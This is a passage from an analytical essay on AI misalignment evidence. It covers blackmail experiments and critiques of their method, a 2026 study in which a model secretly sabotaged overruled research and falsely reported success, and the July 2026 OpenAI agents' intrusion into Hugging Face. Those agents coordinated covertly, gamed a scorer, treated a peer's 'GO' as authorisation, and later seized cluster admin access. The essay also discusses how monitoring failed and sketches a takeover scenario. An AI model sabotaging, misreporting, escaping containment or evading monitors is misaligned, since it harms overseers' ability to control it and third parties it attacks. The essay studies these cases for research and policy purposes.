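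According to The Decoder, the researchers also told the models not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage, which reduced the harmful behaviour without ending it. The models behaved mostly safely only when nothing threatened them and their goals did not conflict with the company's. This suggests that the threat or the conflict triggered the behaviour, and that the models were not simply malfunctioning. The highest blackmail rate, 96 per cent, came from an artificial scenario and does not predict how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

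In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, think that this kind of research repeats the mistakes of the 1970s, when psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

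Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI studies. Some famous evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. Many studies also lack a proper control. If a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, and it wavers, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with how a model responds to equally contradictory information about which of two desserts to recommend, where the same wavering would not be considered a threat to humanity.

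Summerfield and colleagues single out the blackmail scenario as contrived. Its designers acknowledged in their supplementary materials that they had closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues also object to descriptions of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. They point out that a small, close-knit group of researchers wrote most of the papers, and that most of the group already expected very powerful AI soon. Haraway taught feminist scholars to ask about the observer's position in this way, and here the question leads to a practical demand for controls and published counts.

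Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They accept some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong opponent.

### Playing a part

Anthropic's own researchers have since come closer to comparing the model to an actor. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) traced the blackmail largely to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the test required a model to use tools and act on its own. They believe that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by behaving as AI characters, many of them from science fiction, usually do in the text models first learn from. In a related test, Claude Sonnet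 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Bender therefore had a point about fiction, but a model connected to a real mailbox would send a real threat, whatever story it was continuing. A system can also be goal-directed in the sense that matters for prediction without having beliefs or desires, so the objection to mentalistic language weakens the researchers' descriptions more than it weakens the danger. The same objection does weaken the step from one blackmail attempt to a catastrophe, because a model that plays a schemer in one scenario may play a loyal clerk in the next, and a lasting bid for power would require an aim that persists across scenarios.

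Kutasov and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this explanation. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

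heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original evaluation. A perfect score can mean less than it seems to, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. It had trained another model, Sonnet 4.5, in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside replication of two of the original scenarios, points the same way. Every model clearly refused to commit corporate espionage, and the blackmail scenario produced refusals or unfinished hedging. The replication ends with a call for harder and less public scenarios.

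### Later experiments

*SchemeArena* (2026) partly meets the demand for controls by varying the experimental conditions separately. An explicit long-term goal was the main trigger for scheming, which in this literature means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. When the instructions included a long-term goal, the four models schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' suspicion that much of the behaviour begins with the instructions. But the finding is hardly reassuring about how companies will use agents, since people give agents long-term goals in order to achieve something.

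In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the strongest follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory. According to the project's records, it had already objected to the project on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it. In the case they describe at greatest length, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective and then reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

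They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model classified the results. They counted secret sabotage separately from open intervention, in which a model blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. The results for seven of the models were as follows:

| Developer | Model | Secret sabotage (of 20 runs) | Open intervention (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
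| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs, and none of the other five models did so. With so few runs, its true rate could be anywhere between about a third and three quarters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test does not obviously explain the sabotage, but there are too few runs to rule that out.

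Lynch and colleagues address several of the earlier complaints by counting how often each behaviour occurred, publishing all 240 transcripts and warning against ranking the models. Their work is still partly open to the charge of contrivance, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's low score may only mean that they never found the version of the scenario in which it would have failed. Their results are good evidence that some current models will secretly override the people in charge under some conditions, but poor evidence of how often this happens in practice.

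Another of their scenarios complicates the idea of misalignment. A fictional founder closing down his company asks GPT-5.5 to write to his investors. In one run, the model sent them a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder out of its explanation, and relabelled the payment in the records. It refused only to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, the model alerted the lawyer and then warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. In the first run, the model helped a man who controlled the records to cheat people who could not see them, a kind of misuse that a power analysis explains well. In the second, it was misaligned with its user because it acted against his intentions, though the investors would have welcomed its warning. Training a model to obey its user more reliably would prevent the second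 outcome but make the first more likely, so someone has to decide whose intentions count, which is a question about power.

Hadshar's remark that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a laboratory is also becoming outdated. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer on a public software project rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Neither case came close to disempowering humanity, but both affected real people and organisations.

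### Two owners and one reward

Suppose that two laboratories train the complaints program from the same data, with the same settings and the same reward for every case it marks as closed. Shareholders own the first laboratory and want to sell the program. A public board with tenants and union members on it governs the second, which will use the program to answer complaints about council housing. Carlsmith's premises fare differently under the change of owner:

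| Premise | Does it change with the owner? |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Hardly. Money affects the date, but both laboratories face the same technical limits. |
| Incentives | Yes. Shareholders want returns, while a public board answers to voters and users. |
| Alignment difficulty | Partly. The technical problem is the same, but owners choose the objective and decide how much testing is enough. |
| Power-seeking | No, as long as the trained models are the same. |
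| Disempowerment | Partly. Owners decide what the system may do and who can switch it off. |
| Catastrophe | No. A permanent loss of human control would be as bad under either owner. |

Both programs will learn to send stock replies, because the reward is the same and the board's good intentions don't affect it. If a much more capable version learned to resist correction, it would do so in both laboratories. Power analysis can't identify this part of the cause by asking who profits.

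A defender of power analysis could reasonably object that the comparison is unfair. Real laboratories choose the rewards for their systems, rather than receiving them from a philosopher, and the choice reflects what the owners value and whom they overlook. Hadshar gives the example of a healthcare screening system from 2019 that learned to predict the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on treating them, and the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. An engineer could explain how the system reproduced the error, but predicting its direction required knowing about unequal access to care, which is the kind of knowledge a power analysis provides.

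Power analysis can therefore explain why people choose some bad objectives and why nobody in charge notices them. But the problem of choosing a stand-in for what one wants extends well beyond the pursuit of private profit. Hadshar cites research on targets that went wrong in schools, hospitals and economic policy, with no AI involved. A public board that wanted tenants' problems solved would still have to choose something to measure.

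Commercial haste may explain part of the blackmail results, since a company in a hurry might well train a model on conversations and then sell it as an agent that uses tools. Anthropic's researchers say instead that training on conversations had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. A slower laboratory would have had more time to find the problem, but it might not have looked. The training text would also have included the science fiction under a different owner. Klein and D'Ignazio's principle of studying the circumstances that produced the data is more useful here than the question of ownership, because it leads researchers to ask who wrote those stories and what a model could learn from them.

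In the 2026 results, models from the same company also behaved differently. Google DeepMind made both the model that secretly sabotaged the experiment 11 times and another that never did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in 13 runs, and its Opus 4.7 did so in 2. The scenario may have suited some models better than others, but a theory based only on ownership would have predicted no difference between models from the same company. All six developers are companies, so the results can't show how models from a publicly governed laboratory would have behaved.

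Ownership matters most once the model exists. The public board could hold the program back until staff had checked a sample of closed cases, and would lose no sales by waiting. The shareholder-owned laboratory would have to explain the delay to its investors. But a government that believes a rival state is ahead also has a reason to hurry, and may be harder to sue.

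## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: runaway agents or company negligence

Experiments in simulated offices leave some doubt about how much of a model's bad behaviour comes from the model and how much from the people who designed the experiment. The same doubt arose over a real incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Some safety researchers saw it as an early loss of control. Several critics of the industry thought OpenAI had skipped ordinary precautions and was letting its product take the blame.

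### What the agents did

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports of 26 August 2026, OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The second is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

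The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular fault in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. On 8 July, some agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared piece of software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face that ran from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

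The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face just to pass a test. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of earlier tests there, and only secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their flags, and they could have submitted the ones they already had.

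### The negligence reading

The headline of OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners in addressing a security incident. Timnit Gebru called this "a masterclass in branding and marketing", as Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* In her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to break into its systems, and the culprit turned out to be OpenAI. She would have thought that "someone would go to prison or something". Instead, she wrote, people were discussing the models' capabilities and "rogue" models, "not what OpenAI just did".

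Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, makes the same charge on engineering grounds. She calls the incident a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility and sidelining very basic engineering practices", which "could have perfectly prevented" it. She adds that OpenAI finds it convenient to credit the models with autonomy and intent they don't have, because this lets the company escape responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

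Eryk Salvaggio makes the argument at greatest length in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), an essay published at Cybernetic Forests. He traces the attack to three human decisions at OpenAI: switching off the model's safety mechanisms, giving it tasks with no answer and no way to quit, and leaving it an indirect route to the internet. He thinks "off leash" describes the model better than "rogue". He also objects to describing the agents as 1,200 independent minds, since almost all of them were copies of one model. Such copies can catch a mistake or all repeat it. He calls the group a "stochastic flock", after the "stochastic parrots" of the 2021 paper, and says that talk of rogue AI presents a "system from nowhere", as if no one had made it. The phrase recalls Haraway's attack on the pretence of seeing from nowhere, although she was criticising a claim to knowledge rather than accounts of AI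 that omit its builders.

Salvaggio overstates the first decision. OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. On the whole, though, the best evidence for the negligence reading comes from OpenAI's own chronology:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July security response did not grasp what the message board meant |
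| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | The staff on call decided that they need not stop the run |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity put a shared service out of action | Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
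| 19–21 July | An alert went off about agents in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI traced the link to Hugging Face, informed the company and published its first account |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the company had software to monitor what its models write as they work through a task, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's present version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Khlaaf's "perfectly" is a strong word, since the agents also exploited faults that nobody had known about, but OpenAI had most of the means to stop the attack and did not use them.

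The danger was also foreseeable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in July that AI developers had long expected an incident like this (Toner, 2026). This makes OpenAI more culpable, because a company has less excuse for failing to guard against a danger it expects. But developers expected it because safety researchers had predicted that capable agents might escape their confines to finish a task. So Khlaaf's case against the company would be stronger if she accepted more of the safety researchers' account of the agents.

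Some critics go further and wrongly claim that the agents only did as they were told. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, rightly calls switching off safeguards "a human decision", but he also says that the AI "followed specific instructions". The instructions told each agent to use only the intended fault and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into evading it.

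### The loss-of-control reading

OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Cotra goes much further, writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). She had not expected agents to help their "peers" when doing so did not help with their own tasks.

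The independent investigators found plenty of such help. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to run an experiment from which the others might learn how the scorer worked. One leading agent assigned others as recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined it. They acknowledged in writing that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, though all the falsifications they found were small trials.

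OpenAI describes a case in which an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, noting that its users had not asked it to harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though few people would accept that a human employee who did the same had sought permission.

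The July agents steered towards an outcome rather than acting at random, the point on which Bender and Krueger had disagreed. Hundreds of them kept looking for ways to fool the scorer after one approach had failed. This misaligned aim lasted for several days and spread from agent to agent, whereas the blackmail experiments had not shown whether such an aim could last beyond a single scenario.

The agents' aim was narrow, however. If someone had told them that the scorer would accept their flags, they would have lost the main reason for the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the investigation, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune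 (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Early on 12 July, most of the coordinating agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down, and activity on the message board fell sharply. To take over, agents would have to anticipate and survive being shut down.

It is unclear what "more than 50% of the way" measures. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* takes Cotra to mean that within six months agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which is a weaker claim than a takeover in six months. The hidden agents would disable the systems that might detect them. The company, unaware, would keep supplying computing power and building better models, which would extend the operation until it controlled the company. A later event fits the start of this scenario. Between 13 and 19 July, agents that had not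 joined the Hugging Face attack gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, though this set off an alarm, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts. The July evidence makes the first steps more plausible, but we can infer little from it about the later ones, which require agents that want to keep control and can hide it from people for months.

The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay of September 2026, uses the incident to criticise critics of the AI industry. It accuses a surprisingly large number of progressive critics, including Bender and Gebru, of dismissing the reports as marketing. The argument against the marketing theory is good. Outside investigators had revealed several of the hacks against the companies' wishes, an employee who resigns with a warning is not obviously trying to promote his employer, and Americans have become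 warier of AI. In a Pew poll, 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about it in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

"Denier" fits Gebru badly, though. In July she complained that OpenAI was underplaying the seriousness of what happened. Later, replying to someone who wanted her to debunk a heavily anthropomorphic account of the incident, she compared the risk talk to debating whether the Cookie Monster is real. She accepts that the intrusion was serious but rejects that account of it. The quotation from Bender dates from 2023, so it cannot show how she judged events in 2026. The Nation's essay also calls the companies' engineers incompetent to handle the dangers they have created, so its own case for fear relies partly on negligence.

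### Containment, behaviour and responsibility

The negligence reading best explains why the containment failed. OpenAI left monitoring off, restarted its tests after a serious warning and did not pass information from one team to another that needed it. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers thought the attack was noisy, relied on old techniques and should have failed, which suggests that weak defences mattered as much as clever agents.

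None of this explains why the agents used the gap. OpenAI looked for the explanation in the research model's training and found that forms of cheating had become more common as the training went on. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made it more likely to do such things again. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together using an approved tool, and believes that they carried this habit over to situations without the tool. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more frequent during training. The complaints program made the same kind of mistake, but this system is far more capable.

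Still, OpenAI chose the rewards and set the tasks, including those that nobody could solve, and it profits from agents that persist. Salvaggio is right that a company that trains a model to find security faults should expect it to find them. Although he would probably not welcome the description, his account is close to an explanation of misalignment.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute offers a better way to relate the two readings. In remarks quoted by Combs, he compares the incident to a chemical company's new product eating through its container and spilling into the neighbourhood. People would demand accountability and stronger guardrails, he says, rather than marvel at the chemical. On this point he agrees with Gebru, who had attacked his institute's open letter three years earlier. The company would be to blame whatever the cause, but someone would still have to find out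 why the chemical ate through the container, or the next one might fail too. The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money similarly blames OpenAI's "profound negligence" for the incident but says that anyone who therefore thinks it no big deal "misses the point".

The argument about the word "rogue" is about responsibility. Saying that a model went rogue makes the event sound like something that happened to the company, and listeners start to wonder about the model's powers when they should be asking who approved the test. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher whom Straight Arrow News quotes in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, suspected that OpenAI might have intended to blur people's sense of what AI can do. The claim that "no human directed" the intrusion is also legally useful to a company, because computer-crime law usually depends on whether a person intended the unauthorised access.

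The word does not always have this effect, and can also be used to justify new law. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that Lieu presented as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. By late August OpenAI had also admitted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it had missed early signals, although admitting fault does a company less harm than being prosecuted. Gebru's objection was a fair criticism of the 21 July announcement, but it is less fair to what OpenAI published five weeks later.

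The two readings conflict only when their supporters overreach. Khlaaf overreaches in denying the agents any autonomy, if that means they did not direct their own actions. A safety researcher would overreach by treating the agents' behaviour as an excuse for OpenAI. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. How much weight each problem deserves depends on what the same agents would do under a more careful operator.

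### Evidence that could separate the readings

If OpenAI had corrected everything on Salvaggio's list, Hugging Face would probably have been safe on either reading. But if misalignment was an important cause, some agents would still have looked for a way out. Investigators therefore need to count attempted escapes as well as successful ones, and see how the count changes when they alter one condition at a time. They could remove the impossible tasks, let agents report a broken task and stop, or use a model whose training had never rewarded cheating.

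OpenAI has published a few results of this kind. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. In a further experiment, OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software its customers use could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

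Those results favour the critics who blame the set-up, but even a low rate of attacks can be dangerous when a company runs many agents. If one agent in ten attacked infrastructure under test conditions and only one in a thousand did under customers' conditions, a company running 50,000 agents for customers would still have 50 that attacked. In July, hundreds of agents soon had access to what one had discovered. The experiments were also preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself.

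Outsiders could not repeat them. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about a period that OpenAI chose. The agreement left out the three things one would most like to know: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

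The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Haraway's question about where an account comes from matters here because the best evidence about why the agents misbehaved comes from the company that trained them, and the best independent evidence about what they did comes partly from one of the models involved. Many of the findings embarrass OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe, but information is missing on the points where a company would have most to lose.

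METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Nation counts four companies hacked by Anthropic's agents and one hacked by Meta's, so the behaviour does not occur only under OpenAI's management. But these companies train their models in similar ways and compete for the same customers, and all of them may be careless. Incidents also become public only when containment fails, and a laboratory whose barriers held might have seen just as many attempts without outsiders hearing of them. METR wants companies to log all such incidents, which would provide the missing count of attempts. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, including how training gave rise to the agents' apparent motives.

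To judge the negligence reading, investigators would need different records, ones that show who saw the alert of 27 June, what those people expected to happen if the run continued, and what OpenAI would have lost by stopping it. An analysis of power raises these questions, which work on the model could not answer.

### What each reading would change

The two readings lead to remedies that overlap more than the quarrel suggests:

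| Remedy | Effect on containment | Effect on the agents' behaviour | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Makes carelessness expensive | Indirect, through the company's incentives | Decides who pays or faces punishment |
| Independent audit | Finds weaknesses before agents do | Can measure how often agents try to escape | Produces evidence that the company does not control |
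| Engineering standards | Strengthen the barriers directly | Little | Give a court something to judge the company against |
| Changes to training | Fewer agents test the barriers | Direct | Little |
| Pauses | Give engineers time for repairs | Give researchers time to study the cause | None, unless someone outside can enforce them |

Gebru's remark about prison points to liability, the remedy that follows most directly from the negligence reading. Liability would have given someone at OpenAI a personal reason to stop the run in June. Where prosecutors cannot prove intent, a legislature could make companies pay for the damage their agents do without requiring proof of fault. This seems fair because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, after which there may be nobody left to sue and no company rich enough to pay. Harsh penalties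 could also make companies hide the smaller incidents that everyone needs to learn from.

One way round that difficulty is to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, by law if necessary, as a reader suggested in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of the independent report. The board looks for causes and leaves liability to the courts. Representative Greg Casar, responding to the first announcement, asked for compulsory independent testing and compulsory disclosure of security incidents. People who fear an AI takeover and people who think the idea absurd could both support these measures, because neither group can trust a company's account of its own accident.

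Khlaaf's engineering demands are close to OpenAI's new plans. OpenAI says it will isolate risky tests more strictly, monitor all of them, and expect staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had covered the 27 June alert, the staff on call would have had to stop the run. Monitoring is the weak point. AI systems do much of it, and Greenblatt, who analysed most of the transcripts, concluded in a post on X that researchers do not yet have a good way to oversee the aims of large groups of agents.

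OpenAI could only have arrived at its changes to training by explaining the agents' behaviour. It now rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The first change addresses Salvaggio's complaint that the models had no way to quit. Neither change is guaranteed to work, since Anthropic's training against blackmail did not carry over reliably to new situations.

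OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. The pause cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, which is some evidence that it took the matter seriously. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI, which had restarted its tests on 7 July, also decides when it is safe to continue.

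## A study of how the AI safety field forms its beliefs

METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, belong to a small field in which people often share funders, move between the same employers and read the same forums. Anyone who relies on them for an account of catastrophic risk has reason to ask how they form their beliefs. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examines the social, intellectual and organisational practices that sustain it.

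Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors were colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. She says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they began in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They then examined careers advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prizes. Early on, Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would be worth doing if the community dissolved by 2023. The fund collapsed when the exchange went bankrupt, but the field kept growing.

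### Four mechanisms

Many newcomers discover the field through online community-building, the first of the four mechanisms that Ahmed and colleagues describe. For example, a computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follow the arguments on web forums. Advisers at the careers website 80,000 Hours encourage her to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and they list jobs working on AI risk.

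AI forecasting turns the community's worries into numbers that other people can cite, such as a date for AGI or a probability of extinction. In safety research, the third mechanism, researchers often post their papers on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them. Prize competitions, the fourth, pay people to work on the questions that funders consider most important. Future Fund (2022), for example, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, including how likely people were to lose control of it.

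The mechanisms reinforce one another. Someone who discovers the field on a forum may later publish a paper there that cites a forecast, then enter the paper for a prize whose judges read the same forum.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that these practices sustain the community, and that its ideas have lasting influence because its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. They also say that anyone evaluating the field's claims needs to understand the culture behind them. But they do not argue that any particular belief about AI is false. They chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more insular than other fields of its size.

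Ahmed is more sceptical when she speaks for herself. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that policymakers who give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety have less time for problems whose solutions they could test. On Overthink, however, she agreed with a friend who did not want to discard everything the field works on, and said most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest.

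Announcing a talk by Ahmed, UC Santa Cruz (2025) asked how speculation about AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable. Money and organisation are part of the answer, but so are the systems' capabilities. Ahmed told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT was the main thing that alarmed people on the fringes of the field, though she also called it a marketing stunt. A history based only on grants and forums would leave out some of the evidence that changed people's minds.

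### Longino's norms and strong objectivity

Judging whether a community's habits make its beliefs less trustworthy requires some idea of what good habits are. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and the hypotheses they are supposed to support. If people with more of some hormone behave differently, this is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not just by-products of them. Scientists seldom state such assumptions, and social values can enter science through them. Treating the blackmail experiments as evidence about more capable systems likewise requires assuming that the behaviour carries over.

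People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Longino therefore thinks that justifying a belief means exposing it to criticism from several perspectives as well as testing it against data. She proposes four norms for a community in which criticism can work:

- There must be recognised venues for criticism.
- There must be uptake, which means that members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds.
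- Members and critics need shared public standards by which to judge an argument, and the standards must themselves be open to criticism.
- Intellectual authority must be equal, but "tempered". Relevant knowledge can earn a person more weight, whereas wealth and position should not.

Rolin (2021) distinguishes norms like Longino's, which apply to communities and institutions, from norms that individual scientists must follow. A field of honest people could therefore still fail Longino's norms.

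The philosopher Sandra Harding asked for more, and called it strong objectivity. A community can filter out values its members disagree about, but it will probably miss those they all share. Harding wanted researchers to examine the social causes of their own beliefs, including the true ones, as closely as they examine their subject. She also wanted them to begin some of their questions from the lives of people outside the group. A safety researcher might ask the staff who answered tenants' complaints how they would first notice a failure, before asking other safety researchers. Harding did not think such people would automatically be right.

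Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity as Longino defines it amounts to agreement about local standards. A community could satisfy all four of her norms and still agree on something false. Longino concedes that social criticism can't provide the guarantee philosophers once hoped to get from logic. An outsider who can't check the research can use her norms to judge how much criticism a consensus has withstood, but the norms can't replace the research.

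### The probability of extinction

The belief that AI might cause human extinction is a good one to test the norms on, because people give numerical estimates of its probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

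The tournament was a good venue for criticism by Longino's standards, because it brought people from outside the field into the argument. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, also ran a contest for essays on its assumptions about AI and received 135 submissions. But much of the daily argument among safety researchers happens in places they control. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, nobody can join the AI Alignment Forum without winning significant trust from existing members, and working professionally on alignment is not enough. The article also quotes the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, later a guest on the Sanders panel, for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were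 too busy.

The last reason has some merit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time there are newer models. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers hand the work to ChatGPT. Researchers who skip peer review may lose little expert scrutiny, but they also miss out on readers who do not share their assumptions.

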